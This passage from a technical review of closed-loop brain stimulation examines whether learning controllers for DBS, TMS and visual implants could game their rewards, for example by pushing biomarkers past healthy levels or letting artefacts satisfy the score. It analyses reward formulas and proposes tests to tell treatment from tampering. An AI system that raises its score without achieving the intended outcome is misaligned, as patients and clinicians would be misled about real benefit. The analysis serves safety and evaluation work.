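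The slow improvement has also changed how researchers think RNS works. They originally assumed that each burst stopped a seizure as it began. *The Neurostimulationist will see you now* questions this because the device stimulates extensively every day and patients improve gradually. It also cites work in which changes in connectivity during the first year of treatment correlated with the fall in seizures. According to *Interictal short-term high-frequency cortical stimulation modulates epileptogenic zone and distributed network*, patients who improved by more than 90% had weaker connections between seizure-onset zones in the alpha and beta bands and stronger ones in the gamma band. Long-term benefit may also depend on stimulation that arrives when there is little epileptic activity.

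Rao and Rolston (2023), in *Unearthing the mechanisms of responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy*, therefore question whether the leads need to sit at the seizure focus and whether the device should wait for epileptic activity. Piper and Tisdall report that clinics now generally set the device to respond to fast activity between seizures, so it stimulates often. The evidence for slow network change is mostly correlational, and fewer seizures could themselves change the network. Some bursts of stimulation may well stop seizures too. But if the network does reorganize, the pattern the physician first chose may go out of date, and the detection count becomes harder to interpret.

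### Threshold rules: adaptive DBS

US regulators approved adaptive DBS on 20 February 2025, according to *Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026). The approval covers an optional programming feature for Medtronic's existing Parkinson's system. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* describes Parkinson's as the only condition for which US regulators have approved adaptive DBS.

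The clinician chooses a frequency band for the patient, usually within the beta range, and sets a minimum and a maximum current. The system works in one of two modes. In single-threshold mode, the current rises quickly when beta power goes above the threshold and falls when it drops below, to cut short long bursts of beta (more than half a second, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues). In dual-threshold mode, the current rises slowly while beta is above the upper threshold, falls slowly while it is below the lower one and holds steady in between, so it roughly follows each dose of medication as it takes effect and wears off. According to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, beta has to stay past a threshold for 1.2 to 2 seconds before this mode responds, partly to keep the device from reacting to a change in its own stimulation as if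 it were a change in the brain.

A proportional rule has no thresholds. In *Case report*, Isaias, Caffi and colleagues (2024) made the stimulation current rise linearly with beta power in one patient who had trouble walking.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the ADAPT-PD trial, the main evidence for the commercial system. The trial enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous DBS. The investigators evaluated 40 of them in dual-threshold mode and 35 in single-threshold mode. Thirty people tried both modes for 30 days each, in random order and without knowing which was which. The main outcome was measured with a diary of "on" time (the hours when symptoms were under control) without troublesome dyskinesia. A participant counted as a success if they lost less than two hours of this time a day compared with continuous DBS.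 The success rate was 91% in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode, against a target of 50%.

This is decent evidence that adaptive DBS is about as good as continuous DBS for people who tolerate it, but much weaker evidence that it is better. The investigators chose the two-hour margin after the fact, and participants knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation. Single-threshold mode used 15% less energy. Cleveland Clinic's *Trial: Adaptive DBS Is Tolerable, Effective and Safe* reports that 40 of the 45 people who completed the study chose to keep access to the adaptive modes, which suggests that most were at least content. The trial is useful for studying tampering because success depended on the diary rather than on beta power.

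A clinic has no such protection if it judges its settings by the biomarker. If it counts a patient as well treated when beta spends most of the day between the two lines, moving the lines further apart will improve the figure immediately. A clinician with a beta trace and no agreed procedure could do this without meaning to, and Monje and colleagues note that there is still no standard protocol for setting up adaptive DBS. A setting that looks right in the clinic may also be wrong at home. Nakajima, Shimo and colleagues (2021), in *Case Report*, found that one patient's brain signal fluctuated less inside the hospital than outside it.

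### Settings tuned by search

A trial at the University of California, San Francisco used a computer search to choose the signal for each patient. The final report, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024), covers four men. An earlier version by Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2023), *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, describes the first three in more detail.

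The search covered a wide range of frequencies in the subthalamic nucleus and the cortex, at several stimulation strengths, to find the best predictor of each patient's most bothersome symptom. Beta showed the expected peaks with stimulation and medication off, but with stimulation on it tracked symptoms at home in only one of five hemispheres. Gamma activity at half the stimulation frequency was the best predictor, and it was high when patients had too much movement. The implant then followed a simple rule that lowered the current when gamma was high and raised it when gamma was low.

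Recordings by Wiest and colleagues and by Mathiopoulou and colleagues showed that stimulation can create this signal, so the device was partly producing its own input. Oehrn and colleagues still had reason to trust the signal, because gamma was present near that frequency with stimulation off, and it rose and fell with medication while the stimulation stayed the same. If a patient's gamma came only from the pulses, the same rule would cut the current in response to the current's own effect, and might leave the patient undertreated.

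The rule also gave the wrong response during sleep. Gamma fades at night, and the device raised stimulation when gamma was low, so the current stayed at the high setting for 96% of the night. Night-time energy use was about 36% higher than with continuous DBS. This behavior did not result from any search, and NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024) reports no negative effect on sleep.

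The investigators tested the benefit by switching patients at random between adaptive and continuous DBS in blocks of several days, for about a month of each. Patients did not know which they were getting. On adaptive DBS, the first three patients spent less time with their most bothersome symptom, and the opposite symptom did not get worse. Wrist sensors also recorded steadier movement in the two patients whose symptoms they could measure. Oehrn told Live Science, in *Real-time brain stimulation slashes Parkinson's symptoms by half in trial*, that adaptive stimulation halved the duration of symptoms. Four men are too few to establish how often this would work, but the blinding and independent outcomes make the trial more informative than its size suggests.

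In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026) timed stimulation to individual steps in five people with walking problems. A program tried every frequency band between 2.5 and 50 Hz at every recording site and scored each on how accurately it detected the swing of the opposite leg. The best signal came from the cortex in five hemispheres and from the pallidum, a deep target for stimulation, in four. The implant raised the current from half to full strength whenever the signal crossed a threshold, and staff fine-tuned the settings by hand.

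The current had to change within 100 to 500 milliseconds, about as fast as the ramps that made Ansó and colleagues' controller trigger itself. Louie and colleagues switched off the amplifier for a millisecond at a time to limit artefact, and made the ramps faster until side effects appeared or detection got worse. They report no runaway feedback. Detection was 18.6% better than chance on average, so the device still mistimed many steps.

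Three of the five patients then tried continuous DBS and two step-timed settings at home, for 8 to 10 days each, in a double-blind crossover. One setting raised the current during the leg swing and the other lowered it. With the first, the odds of reporting fewer falls were about four times higher than with continuous DBS, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 20.22. One of the three never fell under any setting, so this result comes from two people. Freezing episodes did not decrease overall and became more common in one patient. Reported stiffness was worse under both step-timed settings, which a score based on falls alone would not have shown.

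According to BCI, Decoded, setting up the device took an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours each, and some candidate settings caused temporary side effects, although the paper's abstract reports no adverse events. A companion study, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026), *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease*, adjusted stimulation to what the person was doing, such as sitting or walking. Only four people received the treatment, and BCI, Decoded reports that this study's decoders were also fixed.

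Tampering was unlikely in the Oehrn and Louie searches because they scored each signal on how well it predicted something outside the signal, a symptom in one case and a leg movement in the other. Neither search scored stimulation on how far it lowered the signal. At worst, they could pick a signal that predicted well by chance or because of an artefact.

A small epilepsy trial in Piper and Tisdall's list of registered studies comes closer to the risky design. It is designed to compare clinician-chosen DBS settings with settings optimized from the power spectrum of the patient's brain activity, in 20 people. The listed primary objectives are differences in that same power. The investigators may well count seizures too, but if they don't, the optimized settings could score better without preventing any.

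### Which implants learn in late 2026

The approved devices follow rules that clinicians set, and so did the implants in these Parkinson's trials once the researchers had finished tuning them. Machine learning helped to choose the signal for the San Francisco device, and the implant then compared that signal with a threshold, although NIH describes the device as a machine learning system that adjusts stimulation in real time. The controllers in the Duke trial learned from recorded sessions. None of these systems keeps learning while the patient lives with it.

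Several trials of implants that both record and stimulate are under way. When Piper and Tisdall checked the US trial registry on 30 January 2026, two RNS trials had finished recruiting, one for generalized epilepsy (80 to 100 people) and one for Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, a severe childhood-onset epilepsy (24 people). A British trial called CADET was recruiting 22 children with the same syndrome for DBS, and a follow-on study will test adaptive stimulation and seizure sensing in up to 20 of them. For psychiatric disorders, researchers are also testing implants that stimulate in response to a detected signal.

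The German company CorTec is testing an implant for a different purpose, helping people regain arm movement after a stroke. Its Brain Interchange device records and interprets brain activity, and stimulates the brain to help it reorganize. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports that surgeons in Seattle implanted the first device in July 2025 and the second in February 2026, and that the trial has US government funding and is still enrolling. The lead investigator says the first participant's progress encouraged the team to go ahead with the second. That progress is a reasonable basis for continuing the trial but is little evidence of whether the device works. If the stimulation rewires the brain as intended, anyone who later adds a reward based on the recorded signal will have to keep checking what that signal means.

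### Are approved devices too simple to tamper?

A sceptic could fairly say that worrying about reward tampering is premature. An approved adaptive stimulator has no reward, so it cannot tamper with one under the definition Everitt and colleagues use. It only raises and lowers a single current within limits set by a clinician. The RNS and ADAPT-PD trials judged success by diaries, so the evidence for these devices does not depend on the signals they read.

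This seems right for the implant alone. But in the approved product, the stimulation pulses can still affect the recording. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* describes eight patients on the commercial dual-threshold system, six of whom chose to stay on it. Overall well-being improved, although the patients knew which mode they were in. One of the programming problems was "artifact-related maladaptation", in which artefact led the device to adjust the stimulation wrongly. This was a malfunction rather than tampering because nothing selected the wrong adjustments for their score, but an optimizer working on the same hardware could do so.

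The signal can also change when the rule is fixed. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that in an early trial in patients, the share of time spent stimulating tended to keep falling, as it did in the rats, although the threshold stayed the same. This trial also included blinded ratings, in which movement scores improved by 50%, a good reason to think the treatment was working.

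The sceptic's case is weakest on tuning. A clinician who watches the patient walk before changing a threshold is using an independent outcome, and will probably notice if beta has improved but the patient has not. The clinician might miss this when adjusting the device remotely from a beta trace. If each patient needs 30 hours of expert attention, as in the gait study, clinics and manufacturers also have an obvious reason to hand the work to software. That could turn a threshold device into one tuned by search without changing anything in the patient's head. A reviewer can already ask for a tuning log showing how many settings the clinic or the software tried, what score it used to rank them, and whether anyone examined the patient before choosing.

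## Choosing the neural signal and writing the reward

A tuning log records which score someone used to rank the settings. The designer of a learning controller must write that score in advance, and training will optimize the controller for exactly what is written. The designer must decide which feature of the brain signal to measure and what the controller should do to it.

### Three forms of reward

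The simplest reward pays the controller for pushing the biomarker down, or for pushing it up if a high value is a good sign. With $b$ as the current reading, the reward is

$$r = -b \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = b$$

When a lower reading always earns a higher reward, a strong optimizer keeps lowering the reading until the hardware, a safety limit, the physiology or another term in the reward stops it. The point where it stops may have nothing to do with the patient's health. Optimization can also push brain signals outside their natural range. *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019) reports that images designed with a computer model of the visual system could drive neurons in a primate's visual cortex beyond their naturally occurring levels of activity. A stimulator's electrode acts on neurons more directly than those images did.

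A designer can instead reward the controller for keeping the reading between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$:

$$r = -\max(0,\; L-b,\; b-U)$$

The reward is zero inside the range and falls steadily outside it, so moving a reading that is already in range cannot increase the reward. If the reward also penalises energy use, training will favour the lowest-energy setting that brings the reading into range, which usually leaves the reading close to the limit nearest its untreated value.

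A range limits the reward available from tampering but does not prevent tampering. In the invented example of patterns A and B, an upper limit of 8 would give both patterns a score of zero. Training would no longer favor B, which left the symptom untouched, but it would not favor A either, and it would favor B again if B used slightly less energy.

Many published rewards have an upper limit and no lower one. The Duke reward is like this, and so is the one that Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, used to train a controller on a simulated rat brain. Slightly simplified, it is

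$$r = \begin{cases} -\kappa\,(b-\tau) & \text{if } b > \tau\\ R\,(1-\alpha E/E_{\max}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, $E$ measures the stimulation current, and the other symbols are constants. The reward depends only on the biomarker when it is above the threshold, and only on the current when it is below. The trained controller cut activity between 7 and 35 Hz by 45.2%, with 80% less charge than continuous stimulation. The penalty on current probably discourages deep suppression, since that tends to take more stimulation. But it doesn't rule it out, because a pattern that flattened the signal completely using little current would still earn nearly the full reward.

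Having a threshold in the formula does not guarantee even that much. Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, set a threshold of 0.35 and, when average beta is below it, pay

$$r = \left(10\,(0.35-b)\right)^2$$

The controller loses the same amount above the threshold. A reading of 0.25 therefore earns 1, a reading of 0.15 earns 4 and a reading of 0.05 earns 9. The further beta has already fallen, the more the next drop earns, so this reward gives the controller a stronger incentive to drive beta to an extreme than the plain $r=-b$ does. The paper describes the reward as discouraging unnecessary stimulation, but the formula has no term for stimulation.

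The remaining option is to match a target pattern across several recording channels. If $y_i$ is the response on channel $i$ and $y_i^*$ is the response the designer wants there,

$$r = -\sum_i (y_i - y_i^*)^2$$

If the reward measures how closely recorded activity matches a target pattern, an optimizer will bring every recorded channel as close to its target as it can. This reward is probably harder to satisfy by accident than a single threshold, because an artefact would need the right shape on all the channels at once. But it doesn't constrain tissue that no channel records. When the controller can't reach the exact target, it produces the nearest pattern it can, which may be numerically close and still affect the person differently. The designer also needs far more knowledge to choose the target pattern than to choose one threshold.

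All three formulas still score the reading, so an artefact could satisfy any of them.

### A controller that went past healthy

Carter and colleagues rewarded their controller for lowering a signal. Their simulated brain has ten neurons in each of four regions: the thalamus, the subthalamic nucleus, and the inner and outer parts of the globus pallidus. Every 100 milliseconds, the controller chooses the frequency $f$ (0 to 185 Hz) and amplitude $A$ (0 to 5,000 microamperes per square centimetre) of the stimulation it applies to the subthalamic nucleus. Each training episode consists of ten choices, and training lasted at most 5,000 choices, or a little over eight minutes of simulated time.

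Earlier simulated controllers often learned from an "error index", which counts how often the thalamus fails to pass on a pulse from the cortex. That is close to what the circuit is for, but nobody can compute it in a patient, because nobody knows which pulses the thalamus was supposed to relay. Carter and colleagues wanted a controller that could go on learning after implantation. They chose a measure of synaptic activity in the inner globus pallidus, which they argue can be inferred from LFP recordings. Their reward is

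$$r = -0.68\,r_1 - 0.32\,r_2, \qquad r_2 = 0.85\,\frac{f}{185} + 0.15\,\frac{A}{5000}$$

where $r_1$ is the power of that synaptic signal between 1 and 20 Hz and $r_2$ is the charge for stimulating. They put most of $r_2$ on frequency because repeated high-frequency stimulation can cause a weak voice, eye-movement problems and nausea.

The results, in the paper's own units, were as follows. The differences from healthy are simple subtractions.

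| | Rewarded signal | Difference from healthy | Beta power in the same region (not rewarded) | Current used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy model | 2,200 | 0 | 348,000 | none |
| Untreated | 3,140 | +940 | 896,000 | none |
| Fixed stimulation | 1,360 | −840 | 361,000 | 494 |
| Learned controller | 1,260 | −940 | 336,000 | 341 |

The learned controller pushed the signal exactly as far below the healthy level as the simulated disease had pushed it above. The reward did not discourage this, because the score rises whenever $r_1$ falls and the formula does not include the healthy value of 2,200. Carter and colleagues count the drop from 1,360 to 1,260 as a 7.35% improvement on fixed stimulation, although it moved the signal further from the healthy level.

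If the score had measured only closeness to the healthy value and ignored energy, fixed stimulation would have come out slightly ahead at −840, and the learned controller would have tied with no treatment at −940. A controller trained on that score would have learned to do something else, but the designer's choice of formula can still reverse the ranking drawn from the same recordings.

This does not prove that the controller would harm anyone. The model simulates neurons but not tremor or speech, so it cannot show whether a value of 1,260 is worse than one of 2,200. Fixed stimulation overshot almost as far at settings that Carter and colleagues chose to represent ordinary clinical practice, and ordinary DBS helps people. DBS may work by replacing a harmful pattern of activity with a different abnormal one that interferes less with movement. If so, the healthy value would be the wrong target.

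Beta power in the inner globus pallidus, which the reward left out, finished within 4% of healthy under both treatments. Judged by beta alone, neither treatment overshot by much. That is mildly reassuring, but beta was computed from the same ten simulated cells as the measure used in the reward, so it isn't independent evidence of how a patient would fare. The error index would have been a better check. It is useless as a reward for an implant, but a designer can compute it in a simulation and keep it out of the reward.

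The energy term $r_2$ is meant to reward saving power, but it barely changed when the learned controller used 31% less current than fixed stimulation. On average the controller stimulated at 135 Hz and 1,690 microamperes per square centimetre, against 130 Hz and 2,500 for fixed stimulation. Putting those averages into the formula for $r_2$ gives 0.671 for the controller and 0.672 for the fixed settings. The values are so close because 85% of the term depends on frequency, which was slightly higher under the learned controller.

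### Can the bandit's result be compared with the healthy brain?

Some of the same researchers later tried a much simpler learner. A bandit algorithm, named after slot machines, has a fixed list of options and learns which one pays best on average. Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, gave theirs 31 settings: six frequencies from 55 to 180 Hz, each at five amplitudes, plus no stimulation. Their algorithm tries every setting for one second, drops the worst performers and then concentrates on the best of those left. The reward, with each part scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

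$$r = -0.7\,P_\beta + 0.1\,q - 0.2\,I$$

where $P_\beta$ is beta power, $q$ is a bonus for moments without current and $I$ is the current used. This is again a reward for pushing beta as low as possible, with a charge for energy.

The algorithm nearly always settled on 155 Hz at 1,000 microamperes per square centimetre. The paper reports a resulting beta power of 189,951 alongside the healthy value of 348,000. Taken at face value, these figures put beta 45% below healthy, a far larger overshoot than the deep-learning controller produced on this signal.

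The obvious worry is that the two papers calculate beta differently. Gupta and colleagues usually average the voltages of the ten cells first, to imitate an LFP, and then measure the beta in that average. Carter and colleagues measured beta in each cell and then averaged the results. The order matters because waves that are out of step partly cancel when they are added together:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{f}(x_i)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\hat{f}(x_i)\right|$$

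If the ten cells had equally strong waves with unrelated timing, averaging the voltages first would typically give less than a third of the figure from the cell-by-cell method. That alone could make a healthy level of beta look like deep suppression. But Gupta and colleagues write that they switched to the cell-by-cell method for this comparison, which should remove the problem.

They also define beta as 13 to 35 Hz, while the earlier paper stops at 30. A wider band can only add power, so this cannot explain the lower figure. The figure may instead be lower because it came from a different program. They copied the results for fixed stimulation and the deep-learning controller from the earlier paper, and their healthy and untreated values are also identical to that paper's. Such figures depend on how a program samples the signal and scales the Fourier transform, and a difference in either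 could change the result by a large factor. The 45% is therefore not a reliable estimate until someone runs the healthy model through the program that produced 189,951.

The claim that beta fell below the healthy level is more believable than the exact size of the gap. A plot in the same paper shows beta staying below the normal brain's level once the algorithm has settled, and Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that symptoms are under control. They have slightly better evidence in another plotted example, where the thalamus stops missing spikes during stimulation. This suggests that the relay is working again, which is closer to a functional result than any level of beta.

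The bandit also lets the patient veto a setting. In one simulated run, the patient objects to the chosen setting after 75 rounds. The bandit deletes that setting from its list and has settled on the next best by round 111. The reward formula does not include discomfort, so the bandit cannot trade it against lower beta, and the patient's objection takes effect whatever the score.

### Trained to lower a response, which then rose

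Simulations like these run for seconds or minutes, and the simulated tissue does not adapt to stimulation, whereas real tissue may. Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a learning controller on 25 healthy volunteers without implants in *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head induces a brief current in the cortex below. A strong enough pulse over the hand area of the motor cortex makes a hand muscle twitch, and the size of the muscle's electrical response shows how excitable the pathway from cortex to muscle is. Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain rhythms through the scalp.

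The controller chose when to deliver the pulses. The sensorimotor cortex has a rhythm of roughly ten waves per second, and earlier studies had found larger muscle responses to pulses that arrive at the trough of a wave or as it rises. Humaidan and colleagues divided the wave into eight phases and let the controller choose one before each trial. Each trial delivered one pulse over a neighbouring motor area and another over the hand area 6 milliseconds later. After 400 trials, two to three seconds apart, they treated the phase the controller had used most as the one it had learned.

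In some sessions they rewarded the program for larger responses and in others for smaller ones. With $M$ as the current average response and $M_0$ as the average before training, the rewards were

$$r_{\text{raise}} = M - 1.5\,M_0, \qquad r_{\text{lower}} = 0.7\,M_0 - M$$

Both formulas reward moving the response as far as possible, although they appear to set targets of 150% and 70% of the starting level. Subtracting a constant from every trial does not change which phase scores best, so a response of twice the starting level still scores higher than one of 1.5 times. The controller could not move the response very far, however, because it had only eight phases to choose from.

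Immediately after training, and again 30 minutes later, the researchers measured responses at the learned phase. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, the average changes from baseline were roughly these:

| | Immediately after | 30 minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to raise the response | 38% higher | 33% higher |
| Trained to lower the response | 11% lower (could be chance) | 38% higher |

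Immediately after training, the program had partly achieved the effect it was rewarded for. Responses differed significantly between the two kinds of session at the learned phase but not at random phases. Half an hour later, responses were well above baseline in both kinds of session, including those in which the program was rewarded for keeping them small.

Humaidan and colleagues think the pulses themselves were responsible. Hundreds of paired pulses at about that spacing can strengthen the pathway they travel through, whatever phase they arrive at, and this slow effect may have masked the effect of phase. The explanation is plausible but not settled. When they pooled all the sessions, responses at random phases had risen after 30 minutes, but there was no significant rise in the sessions with randomly timed pulses and no learning on their own. The EEG connection between the two stimulated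 areas did follow the reward, growing stronger after training to raise the response and not changing significantly after training to lower it.

The muscle responses were real and the controller chose among phases as intended, so it had not tampered with anything. But each reward covered only a few seconds, and the largest effect of the session built up over half an hour. No amount of training on that reward would have taught the controller to avoid this effect, because it arrived after the scoring had stopped.

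How well the program learned is also uncertain. It mostly chose rising phases when rewarded for large responses (19 of 29 sessions) and falling phases when rewarded for small ones (14 of 22), which agrees with earlier work. But in people who repeated a session of the same type, it never chose the same phase twice. The best phase may change from week to week, as the researchers suggest, but noisy learning could produce the same result. A program choosing at random would have about a one in six chance of never repeating a phase across thirteen such pairs of sessions. The researchers excluded 18 sessions because the rhythm was too weak, and they did not test whether anyone's movement changed.

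### Asking for a pattern of activity in the visual cortex

An experiment on artificial vision provides the best human example of matching a target pattern. Electrical stimulation of the visual cortex can make a blind person see phosphenes, which are spots or shapes of light. According to UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026), the participant was a 27-year-old man blinded by a brain injury. Surgeons in Spain had given him a temporary 96-channel implant that could both stimulate and record from his visual cortex.

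In *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*, Moure, Granley and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how the cortex would respond to a given pattern of stimulation. The network also received the activity recorded just before each pulse, because the same stimulation can have different effects depending on what the cortex is already doing. The researchers then used two methods to find the stimulation that should produce a desired response. One uses a second network to propose a pattern quickly enough for real-time use. The other repeatedly adjusts a pattern until the predicted response is as close to the target as possible, which is slower but more precise.

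In the notation used above, the slower method looks for the stimulation $u$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \left(\hat{y}_i(u, x) - y_i^*\right)^2$$

where $x$ is the activity before the pulse and $\hat{y}_i$ is the response the network predicts on channel $i$. A strong optimizer will exploit mistakes in such a prediction if it can, by finding stimulation that the network wrongly expects to hit the target. The researchers guarded against this by delivering the patterns to the participant and recording what his cortex did. Both methods came closer to their targets than conventional ones, with less current, and what he saw was more consistent.

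The recorded responses also predicted what the man saw better than the stimulation settings did. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* lists shape, size, brightness and colour among the features the researchers could predict from these responses. This is direct evidence for scoring the cortex's response and not just the delivered current. The man's own reports remain the better measure of vision, though. The target was still a pattern of neural activity, so a controller could match it closely and produce something he found useless.

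Moure and colleagues found that the responses they could evoke lay on a "low-dimensional manifold" intrinsic to the cortex. They could not set the array's 96 channels independently, because the channels rise and fall together in a limited number of combinations. This probably offers some protection against extreme patterns, but it also means that a designer who specifies an arbitrary target will get the closest response the cortex can produce. It would be sensible to choose targets from responses that the cortex has already produced and the person has already described.

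The study had only one participant, and vision is an unusually favourable case. The man could say what he saw within moments of each pulse, so the researchers could check the neural response against his experience many times in one session. A person with Parkinson's disease could not give such frequent reports on a change in stiffness that takes half an hour.

### What the designer should write down

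A reviewer can judge a reward only if the designer has recorded the reasons for its form. The target range needs an upper and a lower limit, with a reason for each. A patient, unlike a simulated brain, has no healthy version for comparison, so the nearest equivalent is probably the patient's own readings when they are moving well without troublesome side effects. A designer who leaves out the lower limit should record what will stop the controller from pushing the signal down indefinitely. The record should also include the frequency band, the length of the recording window and the order of averaging, because without them nobody can tell whether a later reading of 190,000 is low.

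Designers should calculate the energy penalty for several plausible stimulation settings as well as choosing its weight. This takes a few minutes, and would have shown that the penalty in Carter and colleagues' reward hardly distinguishes their learned controller from fixed stimulation. Designers should also compare the largest possible penalty with the largest possible gain from treatment. If saving energy can add more to the reward than controlling the biomarker, the highest-scoring policy is to switch the stimulator off. The Duke reward avoids this problem because it penalizes even full stimulation less than letting beta rise.

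The time horizon includes how long the device measures before it scores an action and how far ahead training adds up the rewards. In their simulation, Gupta and colleagues found that recordings shorter than 500 milliseconds could not reliably separate good settings from poor ones, while Carter and colleagues scored every 100 milliseconds. Ravivarapu and colleagues trained on episodes of 60 milliseconds, less than one wave at 13 Hz. An advantage of short horizons is that training does not reward a controller for slow changes whose effects appear only after scoring stops, but it does not penalize those changes either, as the TMS experiment showed. The record should list the good and bad effects expected after the horizon ends and who will look for them.

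Evidence that the signal tracks the symptom should come from the patient who will have the device, under the kinds of stimulation the controller can choose. A correlation measured while a clinician slowly raises the current at 130 Hz supports a controller that does the same, but it gives much less support for one that can also vary the frequency and pulse timing and might therefore find something like pattern B. A designer without that evidence can still proceed by restricting the controller to the settings the clinic has tested.

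## Telling treatment from tampering when the signal changes

A controller restricted to settings the clinic has tested will still change the neural signal, because stimulation works by changing brain activity. A treatment that helps lowers beta, but pulses that merely cancel the wave could also lower it. A reviewer therefore can't tell treatment from tampering just by seeing that the signal changed. They have to find out how the signal relates to the symptom, and whether that relation still holds under the stimulation the controller has chosen.

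### Three ways a signal can relate to a symptom

Sometimes the signal is itself the target of treatment. An epileptic seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity, so a device that ends the burst has ended the seizure. A controller could still raise its score falsely if the device fails to detect a burst that is still going on.

In other disorders, the illness may produce the symptom by altering the signal. Suppressing the signal should then help, unless the stimulation also does harm in another way.

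Or the signal and the symptom may occur together only because they have the same cause. For example, the loss of dopamine might produce beta and slowness separately.

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, draw a similar distinction for cancer trials. A treatment's effect on survival may pass entirely through a marker, partly through it or not through it at all. Many brain signals probably belong in the second group, where stimulation affects the symptom partly through the signal and partly by other routes.

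### Five tests

Each of these relations predicts something different when a clinic changes the stimulation.

| Test | The signal is the illness | The signal causes the symptom | The signal only accompanies the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the symptom move with the signal? | Yes | Yes, perhaps after a delay | Often, until something changes the signal alone |
| Does the link survive when something other than stimulation changes the signal? | Yes | Yes | Only if the other method acts on the shared cause |
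| What happens when stimulation stops? | Discharges and seizures return together | The signal returns, then the symptom | Each returns at its own pace, if it had changed at all |
| Does more stimulation move the signal but not the symptom? | No | Not while the symptom still has room to improve | Yes, for some patterns |
| Does the person, informed and off stimulation, endorse the change? | Yes, unless side effects outweigh it | Yes, unless side effects outweigh it | Not on account of the signal |

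**Moving together.** If the signal and the symptom change together, that is weak evidence, because a signal that only accompanies the symptom will usually change with it too. If they don't, that is more informative, provided the clinic has waited long enough. Slowness needs the longest wait, while tremor can take 10 to 20 seconds to settle under thalamic stimulation, according to Hoang and colleagues. Rigidity is the most convenient symptom to check because a clinician can feel it by bending the patient's wrist. Leung, Simpson and Thyagarajan (2025), in *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, report that effective stimulation can reduce rigidity by 70% within 20 to 30 seconds.

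Medication is the obvious other way to lower beta in Parkinson's disease, but levodopa replaces the missing dopamine. If dopamine loss causes both high beta and slowness, levodopa will improve both even if neither affects the other. Neurofeedback, in which patients watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to change it, targets the signal more directly. It no longer needs laboratory equipment. *Neurofeedback as an emerging rehabilitation strategy for Parkinson’s disease* describes patients with fully implanted systems who lowered their beta by a median of 31%.

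Medication is still useful for catching tampering. A clinic can note how well the patient moves when levodopa lowers beta to a certain level, then let the controller lower it to the same level. If the patient is much stiffer the second time, the beta reading no longer reflects the patient's symptoms as it did on levodopa.

Turning the stimulator off removes stimulation artefact from the reading. If slowness then returns while beta is still low, low beta was not what had been preventing it. This test is unreliable soon after surgery because, as Leung and colleagues note, inserting the lead can itself relieve symptoms for a while. A patient who stays well with the device off may therefore be benefiting from the surgery.

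To test the effect of dose, the clinic raises the stimulation in steps and measures the signal and the symptom at each one. If the signal keeps falling while the symptom does not change, there is reason to suspect tampering, but only if the symptom could still have improved. A controller that can also change the timing of pulses needs a similar test for timing.

**Endorsement.** The person needs to know what the device changed and to judge the change with the stimulation off, since stimulation can affect their judgement. Their judgement can override the results of the other tests. Someone who moves faster but can no longer speak clearly may reasonably decide the change was not worth it.

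### What surrogate validation adds

Clinical researchers face the same problem, and they call a biomarker that replaces the real outcome in a trial a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid one, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* puts as four conditions:

1. The treatment improves the outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
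3. The surrogate and the outcome correlate.
4. Once the analysis takes the surrogate into account, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

With $Y$ for the outcome, $S$ for the surrogate and $Z$ for the treatment, the last condition is

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

The signal in the invented example of patterns A and B fails this condition. Pattern B brought the signal to 7 but left the symptom at 10. If pattern A at a higher strength also brought the signal to 7, the symptom should be about 7.

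Real data are harder to interpret. Researchers usually accept the fourth condition when they find no significant leftover effect of treatment, but a small study may be too small to detect one.

A good surrogate can also fail. Suppose beta fully explains a patient's slowness, and a good night's sleep both lowers beta and speeds movement in its own right. If two days have the same low beta but only one has stimulation, the day without it probably followed better sleep, so the patient moves better that day and stimulation looks harmful. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (2023) describes the general problem, in which adjusting for a surrogate that shares a hidden cause with the outcome creates a false link between treatment and outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial protocols, calls Prentice's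 criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

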